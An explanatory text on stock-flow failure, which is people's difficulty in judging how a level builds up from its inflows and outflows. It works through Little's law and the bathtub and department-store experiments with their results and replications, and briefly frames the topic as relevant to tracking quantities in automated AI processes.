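# Stock-flow failure and the judgment of accumulation in automated processes

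## Stocks, flows and how a level builds up

Stock-flow failure is the inability to work out how a quantity rises or falls from what flows into it and out of it. Examples of such quantities are the water in a bathtub, the money in an account and the number of people in a shop. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation*, use the name for a mistake they found even in graduate students who had all taken calculus. The same arithmetic applies to some quantities that build up when AI systems run a process, such as the permissions people have granted the systems, the money the systems have spent and the undiscovered faults in their code.

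After studying this subject, a reader should be able to graph a level from its flows, find when it peaks, choose a flow that holds it steady, and track the flows and level of an automated process in the same way. The experiments on these skills used settings such as tubs, shops and bank balances, so applying their findings to AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, with limited human input) is an inference.

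### Stocks and flows, and how to tell them apart

A stock, or level, is a quantity that exists at a moment and changes only through its flows. A flow is the amount that enters the stock (the inflow) or leaves it (the outflow) per unit of time. John Sterman's textbook chapter *Stocks and Flows* gives a test for telling them apart. If a snapshot froze the scene, whatever you could count or measure in the picture would be a stock. The balance of a bank account on a given date is a stock, but you can't tell from the balance alone how fast the account holder is spending it.

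Units also help distinguish stocks from flows. If a stock is measured in tickets, dollars or litres, its flows must be measured in the same unit per day or other period. A factory that makes 1,200 widgets a day is making them at a rate of 8,400 a week, or 50 an hour. None of these figures determines how many widgets will exist by Friday, because the rate may change before then. The US federal deficit is a flow, in dollars per year, and the national debt is the stock it adds to, yet Sterman remarks that many politicians responsible for fiscal policy are unclear about whether the deficit is a stock or a flow.

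Net flow is inflow minus outflow. Sterman's chapter gives an example from United Nations estimates for 1998, when the stock of people living with HIV or AIDS was about 33.4 million. About 5.8 million people a year were contracting the virus and 2.5 million a year were dying, so the net flow was 3.3 million people a year.

A stock changes only through its flows. Sterman reports that people in his workshops often get this wrong when they map a service desk. They draw an arrow straight from the number of staff to the number of waiting customers, reasoning that more staff make the queue shorter. But adding staff directly affects only the rate at which customers leave, and the queue shortens only if they then leave faster than new ones arrive.

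### The accumulation equation

In words, for any period:

new level = old level + inflow − outflow

Here inflow and outflow are the totals that came in and went out during the period. When the flows vary continuously, the same statement in symbols is

S(T) = S(0) + ∫₀ᵀ (I(t) − O(t)) dt

where S is the stock, I the inflow, O the outflow, and time runs from 0 to T. The integral adds up the net flow over every instant of the period. Turned round, the equation reads dS/dt = I − O: the rate at which the level changes at any moment is the net flow at that moment.

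On a graph of the level, the slope is the net flow. If the net flow is 35 tickets a day, the line rises by 35 tickets each day. It rises more slowly when the net flow is smaller but still positive, stays flat when the net flow is zero, and falls when the net flow is negative. On a graph of the two flows, the change in the level between two dates is the area between the inflow and outflow curves.

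Calculus is useful here but not necessary. Cronin and colleagues point out that anyone can follow the behaviour of a stock by thinking of water in a tub. The level rises when inflow exceeds outflow, falls when outflow exceeds inflow, and stays the same when they are equal. Gonzalez (2017) gives the example of body weight, where a person must burn as many calories as they eat to stay at a steady weight.

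In all three cases, the direction of the level depends on how the inflow compares with the outflow. Most people miss that it doesn't matter whether the inflow itself is rising or falling. **A level keeps rising while its inflow falls, until the inflow drops below the outflow.** In a teaching paper from MIT OpenCourseWare, someone steadily closes the tap over a bathtub, and the tub keeps filling, more and more slowly, until the tap is shut. The national debt grows in every year the government runs a deficit, even if the deficit is shrinking, and falls only when there is a surplus. In the 1998 HIV figures, halving new infections to 2.9 million a year would still have left the number of people living with the virus growing by 400,000 a year, because new infections would still have exceeded deaths. Cronin and colleagues use the term "correlation heuristic" for the mistake of expecting the level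 to follow the shape of its inflow.

### A queue of 200 tickets

For example, a hypothetical help desk has 200 open support tickets and closes 25 a day. It receives 60 new tickets on the first day, then 50, 40 and 30 on the next three days, and 15 a day from the fifth day on.

| Day | New tickets | Closed tickets | Net flow | Queue at end of day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 25 | +35 | 235 |
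| 2 | 50 | 25 | +25 | 260 |
| 3 | 40 | 25 | +15 | 275 |
| 4 | 30 | 25 | +5 | 280 |
| 5 | 15 | 25 | −10 | 270 |
| 12 | 15 | 25 | −10 | 200 |

Between the first day and the fourth, new tickets halve but the queue grows by 40 percent. Its growth slows from 35 tickets on the first day to 5 on the fourth. A manager who watches only new tickets may well report that the trouble is half over.

Suppose new tickets had then settled at 25 a day. The queue would have stayed at 280, because matching the inflow to the outflow stops the growth but doesn't clear the backlog. To get back to 200, the desk must close 80 more tickets than it receives. With 15 new tickets and 25 closed each day, the net flow is −10 and the return takes eight days. That is twice as long as the build-up took, even though new tickets are arriving at a quarter of their first-day rate. If the desk closed 35 a day, the net flow would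 be −20 and the return would take four days.

### How long things stay

There is another way to arrive at the size of a stock, and it is often the easier one. Average stay is how long an item remains in a stock on average. In a steady state, meaning that the inflow, the outflow and the typical stay are not drifting,

stock = inflow × average stay

Operations researchers call this Little's law, after John Little, who published a proof in 1961. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, apply it to a student who receives 50 e-mails a day that need an answer and has, on average, 150 unanswered. Her average response time is therefore 150/50, or three days, which can be calculated without timing any replies.

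Little's law follows from the area A under a graph of the number of items in the system over a period of length T. Dividing A by T gives the average number of items, and dividing A by N, the number of items that arrived, gives the average stay. Since N/T is the arrival rate, the average number A/T equals (N/T) × (A/N), which is arrival rate times average stay. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explains that the same area gives both averages because a person standing in a queue can be counted and is at the same moment accumulating minutes of waiting. The order in which items leave makes no difference. The formula doesn't require a steady state if the system is empty at the start and end of the period, as a supermarket is at opening and closing time; it is then exact however unevenly the customers arrive.

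The law helps identify large stocks that build up from small inflows. If two new items arrive each day and each stays a year, the stock settles at 730. Items that stay long can also make up a much larger share of the stock than of the inflow. Little and Graves describe a maternity ward that admits five mothers a day, of whom nine in ten stay two days and the rest stay seven on average. The average stay is 2.5 days, so the ward holds 12.5 mothers on average. By the same arithmetic, the one in ten who stay longer occupy 28 percent of the beds in use.

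The formula gives a single answer only in a steady state, when inflow equals outflow. On the evening of day 4, the invented help desk has 280 open tickets. Dividing by that day's 30 new tickets gives a stay of a little over nine days, while dividing by its 25 closed tickets gives 11.2 days. The outflow gives the right answer for a customer whose ticket joins the end of the queue that evening, if the desk keeps closing 25 tickets a day in the order they arrived.

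### Fixed and proportional outflow

The help desk closes 25 tickets a day whether 50 or 500 are waiting, so its outflow is fixed. A stock with a fixed outflow has no level at which it naturally settles. If 30 tickets keep arriving each day, the queue keeps growing by 5 a day.

Other outflows grow with the stock. If the desk closes no tickets itself, but one in ten of the waiting customers gives up and withdraws their ticket each day, the outflow is kS, with k equal to 0.1 per day. The level settles where inflow and outflow match, at I/k, which is 300 for 30 new tickets a day. Starting from 200, the queue grows to 210, 219 and 227 over the first three days, and its distance from 300 shrinks by a tenth each day. That distance therefore halves about every six and a half days. A paper on feedback from MIT OpenCourseWare shows the same curve with rain falling on dry pavement, where the wet patch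 spreads quickly at first, then more and more slowly as less dry surface remains.

The balance level I/k is Little's law again, because if one in ten items leaves each day, items stay ten days on average. A proportional outflow therefore offers only limited protection, since doubling the inflow doubles the level at which the stock settles.

A few days of records may not show which kind of outflow is at work. If both desks start with 200 tickets and receive 60, 50, 40 and 30 new ones over four days, the first desk's queue goes to 235, 260, 275 and 280, and the second's goes to 240, 266, 279 and 281. If 15 new tickets then arrive each day, the first desk clears its queue in 28 days, but the second desk's queue never falls below 150. Anyone who forecasts a level from today's inflow and outflow is assuming, usually without noticing, that the outflow will stay the same when the level changes.

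### Where the subject comes from

These ideas belong to system dynamics, the study of how stocks, flows and feedback determine a system's behavior over time. Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer who had worked on radar controls and early digital computers, founded the field after joining MIT's new Sloan School of Management in 1956. People from General Electric told him that their household appliance plants sometimes ran three or four shifts and then, a few years later, had to lay off half the staff. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, Forrester recalls ruling columns for inventories, employees and orders on a notebook page. He used the company's own policies to work out each week's hiring, which gave him the starting position for the next week. Employment could swing up and down even when incoming orders stayed constant. He set out the method in *Industrial Dynamics* (1961), and he also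 introduced the picture of stocks as tanks with pipes and valves.

In the following decades, researchers put people in charge of simulated systems of this kind, and people managed them badly. *Bathtub Dynamics* (Booth Sweeney and Sterman, 2000) reports that performance deteriorated quickly with even modest complexity and improved little with repeated trials, unlimited time or payment for good results. The usual explanation was that such systems have too many interacting parts and delays for a human mind to follow, although Moxnes had already suggested in 1998 that people reason with static pictures of changing systems (Phuah, 2010). The usual explanation assumed that people understand the individual building blocks and go wrong only when there are many of them, but few had checked this. Booth Sweeney and Sterman tested it with a single tub, one tap and one drain, and many of their highly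 educated students still could not say how the water would rise and fall.

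## Drawing a level from its flows in the bathtub tasks

Booth Sweeney and Sterman gave each student a picture of a bathtub and a graph showing the rates at which water ran in and drained out over 16 minutes. The tub held 100 litres at the start. The student had to draw how much water the tub held at each moment on an empty graph below, which had the same time axis. Working out the curve of a level from the curves of its flows is called graphical integration.

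Nearly half of the students got the same problem, with the same numbers, about a company's cash balance. The balance started at $100, and the two lines showed receipts and expenditures per week. Everyone had about ten minutes, and nobody received pay or a grade.

The students were taking the introductory system dynamics course at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and the course had not yet covered stocks and flows. They came from 35 countries, and more than half had studied engineering, computer science, mathematics or another science as undergraduates. Almost all had taken calculus, which Sloan required for admission to its graduate programmes.

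Booth Sweeney and Sterman used two patterns of inflow. In the "square wave", given to 182 students, the inflow jumps between a high rate and a low one. In the "sawtooth", given to 150 other students the following semester, it rises and falls steadily. The researchers expected nearly everyone to solve the square wave, and added the sawtooth as a slightly harder test.

### Solving the square-wave task

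The drain takes out 50 litres a minute throughout. The tap delivers 75 litres a minute for the first four minutes, 25 for the next four, then 75 again and 25 again.

For the first four minutes the net flow is 75 − 50 = +25 litres a minute, so the tub gains 25 × 4 = 100 litres and goes from 100 to 200. Because the net flow is constant, the level rises in a straight line. From minute 4 to minute 8 the net flow is 25 − 50 = −25 litres a minute, so the level falls in a straight line back to 100. The remaining eight minutes repeat the pattern. The correct drawing is a zigzag with peaks of 200 litres at minutes 4 and 12 and low points of 100 at minutes 8 and 16.

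In the worked solution in their May 2000 conference paper, Booth Sweeney and Sterman write that the inflow drops to 50 in the second stretch, but the task sheet shows 25. With an outflow of 50, the inflow must be 25 to give the net flow of −25 they state in the same sentence. They also use seconds instead of the sheet's minutes, which doesn't change the shape of the answer.

### Solving the sawtooth task

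The drain again takes out 50 litres a minute, but the inflow from the tap falls steadily from 100 litres a minute to zero at minute 4, then rises steadily back to 100 at minute 8. This cycle repeats.

| Minute | Inflow | Net flow | Litres in the tub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | +50 | 100 |
| 1 | 75 | +25 | 137.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| 3 | 25 | −25 | 137.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −50 | 100 |
| 5 | 25 | −25 | 62.5 |
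| 6 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 7 | 75 | +25 | 62.5 |
| 8 | 100 | +50 | 100 |

A student can draw the curve without the whole table. Phuah's *Can people learn behaviours of stock and flow* reduces the method to three questions. Is the net flow positive, negative or zero? Is the level therefore rising, falling or staying the same? Is it changing faster and faster, slower and slower, or at a constant rate?

In the first two minutes the net flow is positive but shrinking, so the level rises more and more slowly. It peaks at minute 2, when the tap adds water as fast as the drain removes it. The net flow then turns negative and grows in size until minute 4, so the level falls faster and faster. From minute 4 to minute 6 the net flow is still negative but shrinking, so the level falls more and more slowly. After minute 6 the level rises again, faster and faster, until minute 8.

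The amount of water gained or lost is the area between the two flow lines. During the first two minutes that area is a triangle, 50 litres a minute high and two minutes wide, so the tub gains ½ × 50 × 2 = 50 litres and peaks at 150. The tub then loses 50 litres over each of the two triangles from minute 2 to minute 6, which leaves 50 litres at the lowest point.

Calculus gives the level for the first four minutes as 100 + 50t − 12.5t², where t is the time in minutes. This curve is part of a parabola, but students got full marks for any curve that bent the right way at the right times.

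The sawtooth task is harder because the level and the inflow often move in opposite directions, as they do in the first two minutes. In the square-wave task, the level rises whenever the inflow is high and falls whenever it is low, so a student can get the direction right without comparing the inflow with the outflow.

### How the students scored

Booth Sweeney checked each drawing against a list of features, seven for the square wave and eight for the sawtooth, and marked each feature 1 or 0. A student's score was the share of features that were right. The averages were 77 percent on the square wave and 48 percent on the sawtooth.

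| Feature of the drawing | Square wave: students who got it right | Sawtooth: students who got it right |
|---|---|---|
| The level rises when inflow exceeds outflow | 80% | 47% |
| The level falls when outflow exceeds inflow | 80% | 44% |
| The level never jumps | 89% | 99% |
| Peaks and low points come at the right times | 86% | 40% |
| The line is straight, or bends, as it should | 78% | 28% |
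| The slope has the right size | 66% | 47% for the steepest rise, 45% for the steepest fall |
| The right amount is added or removed | 63% | 37% |
| Average score | 77% | 48% |

The errors on the square wave are more surprising. One student in five failed to show the water rising when more came in than went out, and nearly two in five got the amount wrong, although the only arithmetic was 25 times 4. Booth Sweeney and Sterman checked the answers for calculation errors and concluded that the problem was mostly conceptual. On the sawtooth, more than half of the students got the direction of the level wrong. The 48 percent average slightly overstates their performance, because 99 percent earned the point for drawing a line without jumps. The average on the other seven features is 41 percent.

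Different students did the two tasks, so part of the drop might come from a difference between the groups. The square-wave group had also already had two weeks of the course, on feedback and causal diagrams. Kapmeier (2004), in *Findings From Four Years of Bathtub Dynamics at Higher Management Education Institutions*, gave both tasks to the same students in one sitting. In three groups in Stuttgart, the average fell from 83 to 42 percent, from 83 to 52, and from 65 to 34. He always used the bathtub story for the square wave and the cash-flow story for the sawtooth, so the change of story could have made the sawtooth harder. At MIT, though, the story made no significant difference on the sawtooth, with averages of 46 percent for the tub and 51 for the cash balance. The pattern of the inflow is therefore the likelier cause of the drop.

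On the square wave the story did matter. Students with the tub averaged 83 percent and students with the cash balance 69, a difference that chance would produce less than once in 200 trials. Booth Sweeney and Sterman add that no single feature differed significantly between the two stories, but their percentages contradict this. Of the 95 students with the tub, 87 percent showed the level rising at the right times, compared with 72 percent of the 87 students with the cash balance. Those shares give a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far two shares differ beyond chance) of about 6.4, but the table lists 0.05. Several values in that table match those in the table for the sawtooth, so this is probably a copying error.

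Training in mathematics and science helped only a little. Students who had earlier studied a technical field did better on the square wave than those who had studied social science, but this difference disappeared on the sawtooth. Age and having English as a first language made no significant difference on either task.

### "36 percent" and "fewer than half"

Later papers often report the share of people who answered correctly instead of these averages. Cronin and Gonzalez (2007), in *Understanding the building blocks of dynamic systems*, write that only 36 percent of the MIT students answered the bathtub task correctly, and other accounts say fewer than half did. A reader who then finds 77 percent in the original paper may well think somebody has made a mistake.

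The 77 percent is an average score over seven features, while "36 percent answered correctly" is a claim about how many people drew the whole curve correctly. If every student in a class found the right level for minutes 2, 4, 6 and so on in the sawtooth task, and then joined the points with straight lines, each drawing would have five of the eight features right. The class average would be 63 percent, although no student would have drawn the correct curve.

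The May 2000 paper contains no count of fully correct drawings, so the 36 percent can't be checked against it directly. Its results set an upper limit, because a fully correct drawing must include the feature students missed most often. On the square wave, that feature was the amount added or removed, so at most 63 percent of students drew everything correctly. On the sawtooth, it was the way the line bends, and the limit is 28 percent. For both tasks together, the limit is about 157 of the 332 students, or 47 percent.

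"Fewer than half" is therefore true of the two tasks combined and of the sawtooth alone, but it may or may not be true of the square wave. The 36 percent is too high for the sawtooth, but it could be the share for the square wave or for the two tasks combined.

In one of Kapmeier's groups, 23 engineering students in Stuttgart, 83 percent got all seven features of the square wave right, and the average score was 6.22 out of 7, or 89 percent. The two measures are close when most people get everything right but can differ widely when they don't.

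The 36 percent for MIT is easy to confuse with a mean score of 0.36 that Phuah reports for students in Kainz and Ossimitz (2002), who did a surge-tank version of the task before a 90-minute lesson. There is no sign that the MIT figure comes from that score.

The averages are better supported. Kapmeier quotes the MIT results beside his own, and the MIT figures he gives, 83 percent for the bathtub story on the square wave and 51 percent for the cash-flow story on the sawtooth, match the conference paper.

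### What the wrong drawings looked like

In the square-wave task, about one in nine students drew a water level that jumps. In a typical case the water jumps up when the tap opens wide, stays flat for four minutes, and drops when the tap closes partway. The drawing has the shape of the net flow, and its flat stretches are impossible because inflow and outflow are never equal in this task. Another student showed the water falling during every four-minute stretch, whether the tub was gaining or losing water, and then jumping back up at the start of the next. One wrote a correct equation for the level (the initial amount, plus inflow times time, minus outflow times time) and then drew a tub that never loses water.

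Some students assumed that money moves only at the end of each week, and drew the balance as a staircase. Booth Sweeney and Sterman call this "spreadsheet thinking", since a spreadsheet divides time into separate columns. Nearly all of these students were given the cash-flow version, although its graph showed receipts and expenditures running continuously. Others given that version seemed to confuse when payments were made with when an accountant would record them. Many of these students were training for business, and their knowledge of accounting may have hurt their performance. Kapmeier found no spreadsheet thinking in his students' answers to either task, though it was common when the same students drew a factory's inventory.

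The most common error on the sawtooth task was milder. Students worked out the right amount of water for every second minute and plotted the points correctly, but joined them with straight lines even though the net flow was constantly changing. About one student in twenty drew a level that rose and fell twice as often as it should have. Another student ignored the drain for the first eight minutes and then drew the water level suddenly falling.

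Two of the students clearly knew the mathematics. One integrated the flow and got 100t − 12.5t², which leaves out both the drain and the 100 litres already in the tub. The student plotted this correctly up to minute 4 and then drew the level falling, which could not happen in a tub without a drain. The other, who had a PhD in physics, correctly wrote that the net flow is inflow minus outflow, that it equals the rate of change of the level, and that the level is the integral of the net flow. The curve this student drew below bore no relation to the right answer.

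Booth Sweeney and Sterman suspect that many people give the level the same general shape as its flow, a mistake that Cronin and colleagues later named the correlation heuristic. Their best evidence is that 11 percent of students drew a level that jumps in response to the square wave, where the net flow jumps, compared with only 2 of 150 for the sawtooth, where it doesn't. They also point out that 72 of the 150 sawtooth drawings had sharp corners, like the graph of the flow.

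Corners in the drawn level are weaker evidence than jumps that a student copied the inflow. When a student joins the correct points with straight lines, the corners fall at minutes 2, 6, 10 and 14, where the level does peak or bottom out. The inflow's corners come at minutes 4, 8 and 12. A student who copied the inflow would have drawn the tub at its emptiest at minute 4, but this student drew it halfway between its peak and its low point. This student understood which flow was larger and how much water had gone in or out, and missed only that a changing net flow changes the slope of the level.

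Kapmeier found that drawings matching the shape of the flow made up 12, 9 and 23 percent of the square-wave answers in his three groups. On the sawtooth, the share was 19 percent in the largest group and about 10 percent in the other two. Only 16 percent of students in that largest group got the steepest slopes right, so at least 84 percent of their drawings contained an error, far more than the 19 percent that copied the flow. Copying is one of the most common single mistakes in the bathtub tasks, but it can't account for most of the failures.

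### Effort, time and the format of the task

The students had no money or grade at stake, and some may not have tried very hard. Booth Sweeney and Sterman concede that they can't rule this out. They cite a review by Camerer and Hogarth of more than 70 experiments, in which payment sometimes improved performance, often made no difference and occasionally made it worse. They also argue that nobody needs to be paid to add two and two, and that these tasks require knowledge nearly as basic. That argument is weaker because it assumes the tasks are easy, which the results put in doubt. They thought more time would probably have helped, but expected many of the same errors to remain.

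Another objection is that people fill bathtubs and manage bank accounts without trouble, and fail only when a researcher turns these activities into a graph. Booth Sweeney and Sterman accept that people often reason better in familiar settings, but reply that for a manager or an official, a graph or a spreadsheet is the familiar setting. Nobody can watch a national debt grow or a disease spread the way they can watch a tub fill.

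Their example is US government figures on cocaine. The number of people who have ever tried the drug rises whenever someone tries it for the first time and falls only when someone who has tried it dies. In survey data, this number dropped sharply from about the late 1980s, and the Bush administration took the drop as a sign that its war on drugs was working. In 1993 Homer showed that the drop was impossible, because deaths could not have reduced the number so quickly even if no one had tried cocaine for the first time in those years. He estimated that more than 60 million people had probably used the drug by 1995, while the government's figure was about 25 million.

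This is a single case, and failing to notice an impossible number is different from drawing a wrong curve. But the officials had years to study the survey reports, so neither a ten-minute limit nor an artificial task can explain why they missed the number.

### Repeating the tasks with other people

Kapmeier tested students at two institutions. Those at the University of Stuttgart were mostly Germans studying business or engineering, and they worked on a German translation. Those at the Stuttgart Institute of Management and Technology were MBA students from many countries who worked in English, the first language of only 9 percent of them. For comparison, he also gives Ossimitz's (2002) results for students in Austria.

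| Group | Students | Square wave, bathtub story | Sawtooth, cash-flow story |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT (Booth Sweeney and Sterman) | 95 and 71 | 83% | 51% |
| University of Stuttgart, 2002–03 (Kapmeier) | 32 | 83% | 52% |
| University of Stuttgart, 2003–04 (Kapmeier) | 43 | 83% | 42% |
| Stuttgart Institute, 2003 (Kapmeier) | 22 | 65% | 34% |
| Austria (Ossimitz) | 154 on the square wave | 42% | 48% |

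All of these are average scores. The sawtooth results range from 34 to 52 percent, and an earlier Stuttgart group from 2000–01 scored 45 percent. The square-wave results vary much more. The sawtooth is usually the harder task, but Ossimitz's students did slightly worse on the square wave.

Kapmeier thinks the students' fields of study may explain some of the variation. In the 2000–01 group, which averaged only 68 percent on the square wave, nearly nine in ten were studying business, and the later groups had many more engineers and computer scientists. His figures only partly support this. In 2003–04 the engineers averaged 6.22 of the seven features and the business students 5.17, but in 2002–03 the averages were close, at 5.92 and 5.80.

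He also checked whether the students who showed the level rising at the right times in one task did so in the other. He found almost no connection in either University of Stuttgart group, with correlations of −0.01 and 0.27, neither statistically significant. Students who had learned a rule about inflow and outflow should have been able to apply it to the tub and, a few minutes later, to the cash balance. But the groups were small, and so many students got this feature right on the square wave that a strong correlation was hardly possible.

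Teachers have also tried the tasks on schoolchildren. Potash, of Vermont Commons School, used the square wave with four groups. He gave the two groups with the story about money a diagram of the stock and its flows, and asked them to explain in a few sentences what was happening to the balance. Because of this help, the exercise doesn't exactly repeat the one at MIT, but the written explanations can show whether a pupil who drew the right answer also had the right reason.

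More recent replications have changed the story to suit the people taking the test. For *Bathtub Dynamics Revisited: Does Education Background Matter?* (2014), Kapmeier, Happach and Tilebein gave business students the original square-wave bathtub task and two new versions, one about vehicles for engineers and one about applications for business students. The results mostly supported their hypothesis that people do better with a story from their own field. The students even did better on a more complicated pattern in a familiar setting than on a simpler one in an unfamiliar setting. A follow-up with engineering students, *Bathtub dynamics revisited: exploring the engineering domain* (2015), reached much the same conclusion. A 2017 journal article, *Bathtub dynamics revisited: an examination of déformation professionelle in higher education*, also compares experts and novices from different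 fields on the square wave.

The 2014 paper calls for further studies to confirm its findings, and the MIT results suggest the opposite. Business school students should have found a company's cash balance at least as familiar as a problem about water, but they did worse with it on the square wave.

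## Finding when a level peaks in the department store task

Drawing a curve takes several skills at once, so a student who understands how a tub fills can still lose marks in the bathtub tasks for a line that bends the wrong way. In 2002 Sterman published a task that needs no drawing. A graph shows how many people enter and leave a department store in each minute of a half-hour period, and the person taking the test answers four questions:

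- In which minute did the most people come in?
- In which minute did the most people go out?
- At which minute was the store fullest?
- At which minute was it emptiest?

People answer each question by giving a minute or ticking a box for "can't be determined". The questions about entering and leaving check that they can read the graph. The other two require them to work out a level from its flows.

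### Solving the task without arithmetic

On Sterman's graph, the line for people entering is above the line for people leaving until minute 13 and below it afterward. The number of people in the store therefore rises until minute 13, when it peaks, and then falls.

A level that rises and then falls must be lowest at the start or at the end. The area between the lines before minute 13 is the number of people the store gains, and the area between them afterwards is the number it loses. The later area is twice as large, so the store ends with fewer people than it started with and is emptiest at minute 30. Cronin and colleagues asked 12 support staff at MIT's Sloan School which area was larger, and all 12 answered correctly.

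The graph doesn't show how many people were in the store at the beginning, but this number isn't needed to find when the store was fullest. A different starting number would raise or lower the count by the same amount at every moment, without changing when it peaks.

Cronin and colleagues made a 12-minute version of the task for one of their experiments, and its small numbers make it easy to check the method by addition.

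| Minute | Entering | Leaving | Net flow | People in the store, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | +6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +7 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | +9 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +10 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | +12 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +12 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | +10 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | +1 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | −3 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | −8 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | −12 |

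The store is fullest at minute 7, when people enter and leave at the same rate. It then holds 12 more people than at the start. Over the next five minutes it loses 24 people, and it is emptiest at minute 12. The store fills fastest at minute 2, but by then it has gained only 6 people. It empties fastest at minute 9, but at the end of that minute it still holds one more person than at the start.

### How 173 graduate students answered

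Cronin and colleagues gave the original 30-minute task to 173 students in a graduate course on systems thinking at MIT's Sloan School. Most were MBA students, and others came from elsewhere at MIT or from Harvard. All had taken calculus, 71 percent had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 40 percent already had a graduate degree. The students had about ten minutes, and an answer within one minute of the correct one counted as right.

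Almost everyone could read the graph. Of the 173 students, 96 percent found when the most people entered and 95 percent found when the most people left. Only 44 percent found when the store was fullest, and 31 percent when it was emptiest. Whether the questions about the flows or the level came first made no difference. Lakeh and Ghaffarzadegan later gave the task to 400 people for *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* and saw the same failure.

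| Answer | Students who chose it for "fullest" | Students who chose it for "emptiest" |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 1, the start | 0 | 12 |
| Minute 4, when the most people enter | 6 | 1 |
| Minute 8, when the store fills fastest | 50 | 0 |
| Minute 13, when the lines cross | **76 (correct)** | 4 |
| Minute 17, when the store empties fastest | 6 | 51 |
| Minute 21, when the most people leave | 1 | 3 |
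| Minute 30, the end | 1 | **54 (correct)** |
| Can't be determined | 29 | 43 |
| Another answer, or none | 4 | 5 |

Only six of the 173 students confused the inflow with the level by choosing minute 4, although people often summarize the result that way. Fifty chose minute 8, when the number entering exceeds the number leaving by the widest margin. Finding minute 8 requires comparing the gaps between the two lines, so these students subtracted the outflow from the inflow correctly but forgot the people already in the store. More people enter than leave between minutes 8 and 13, so the store must be fuller at minute 13.

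The peak of the net flow accounts for 52 percent of the wrong answers about when the store was fullest and 43 percent of those about when it was emptiest. Among students at Carnegie Mellon University, however, "can't be determined" was a more common wrong answer. It made up 40 percent of their wrong answers about the fullest moment, compared with 33 percent for the peak of the net flow, and 53 percent of those about the emptiest moment, compared with 18 percent. Cronin and colleagues are therefore not quite right that the peak of the net flow was the most frequent wrong answer in all their groups of students.

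### Changing the story

Most people watch their bank balance but rarely care how many shoppers are in a store. Cronin and Gonzalez therefore kept Sterman's graph and told some students that it showed money going into and out of a checking account over 30 days. They recruited 81 students, mostly undergraduates, at a private North American university and paid each $5. To make some students in each story group think harder, they said the researchers would personally inspect those students' answers and use them to compare the university with other highly ranked schools.

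| Story | Told that researchers would inspect the answers | Right about "fullest" | Right about "emptiest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | No | 41% | 33% |
| Store | Yes | 33% | 33% |
| Bank account | No | 32% | 29% |
| Bank account | Yes | 43% | 43% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The students with the bank account and the inspection scored highest, but each group had only about 20 students.

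Cronin and colleagues then tried two other stories with 47 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon. The graph showed either shoppers, water running into and out of a bathtub, or the speeds of two cars travelling in the same direction, where the level is the distance between the cars. The researchers expected the tub and the cars to be easier, because people watch tubs fill and watch the car in front. With the store, 22 percent of students found the peak, compared with 23 percent for the tub and 38 percent for the cars. For the low point, the shares were 17, 31 and 31 percent, in the same order.

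They concluded that the story doesn't matter, but with only 13 to 18 students in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. The 38 percent for the cars is 6 of 16 students, and the 22 percent for the store is 4 of 18. If cars are easier by that margin, a test this small would usually fail to detect it.

A larger comparison in the Netherlands also found no effect. In *The Effect of Individual's Characteristics of Decision Making and Judgment*, Raaijmakers, Korzilius and colleagues gave the store version to 61 business students at Radboud University Nijmegen and a version about a bank to 54 others. The two groups did equally well, so the researchers pooled their answers. A more familiar story therefore probably doesn't help much with this task, although Kapmeier's later students drew better curves when the story came from their own field.

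### Effort and feedback

Telling students that someone would inspect their answers made no difference, but Cronin and Gonzalez couldn't be sure that this made the students try harder. They relied on the fact that it had worked in earlier research on persuasion.

Cronin and colleagues used a stronger incentive with 69 business undergraduates at George Mason University. All the students had up to an hour, but the researchers told 32 of them that they could leave as soon as all four answers were right. Since the task normally takes less than ten minutes, a student who got everything right at once could save most of the hour. These 32 students scored no better on their first attempt than the 37 without the offer. Of those with the offer, 16 percent found the peak and 13 percent found the low point, compared with 19 percent and 22 percent of the others.

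Each of the 32 students then took the paper to the experimenter, who marked the wrong answers without explaining them, and the student tried again with the same graph. On average, students needed 4.6 attempts to get both questions about the level right. The table shows how many students had answered correctly by each attempt.

| Attempt | Right about "fullest" so far | Right about "emptiest" so far |
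|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 13% |
| 2 | 28% | 25% |
| 3 | 56% | 50% |
| 4 | 66% | 63% |
| 5 | 69% | 72% |
| 6 | 72% | 81% |
| 7 to 9 | 81% | 84% |

The rest still had a wrong answer when the hour was up. Many students didn't believe the experimenter when he or she told them that an answer was wrong.

Cronin and colleagues argue that if the mistakes had been merely careless, students would have corrected them as soon as they learned of them. On the second attempt, only 4 of the 27 students who had been wrong about the peak got it right, about the same rate as on the first. On the third attempt, 9 of the remaining 23 succeeded. That is a better rate than their description of slow improvement suggests, but the graph has only a few prominent points, and a student can reach the right one by trying them in turn. The 81 percent therefore probably includes some students who never worked out why minute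 13, or its equivalent on this graph, was the answer.

### Less data, and other ways of showing it

Sterman's graph has 60 data points, and it would be hard to keep a running total in one's head. If that caused the mistakes, a simpler graph should help. Cronin and Gonzalez gave 71 students two simple graphs each. The graphs had either 5 or 21 points, but the shapes were the same. In one shape, the lines for people entering and leaving rose in parallel throughout. In the other, the lines were also parallel but rose to a peak in the middle and then fell. The researchers thought the peak would distract students, who might mistake it for the moment when the store was fullest.

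| Shape | Points | Right about "fullest" | Right about "emptiest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 5 | 37% | 37% |
| Steady rise | 21 | 36% | 42% |
| Rise and fall | 5 | 36% | 36% |
| Rise and fall | 21 | 23% | 31% |

Neither the number of points nor the peak in the middle made a significant difference. When the lines are parallel, the net flow is constant, so the store fills or empties at a steady rate and is fullest at one end of the period and emptiest at the other. Someone who didn't know this could have found the answer by doing five easy subtractions and keeping a running total.

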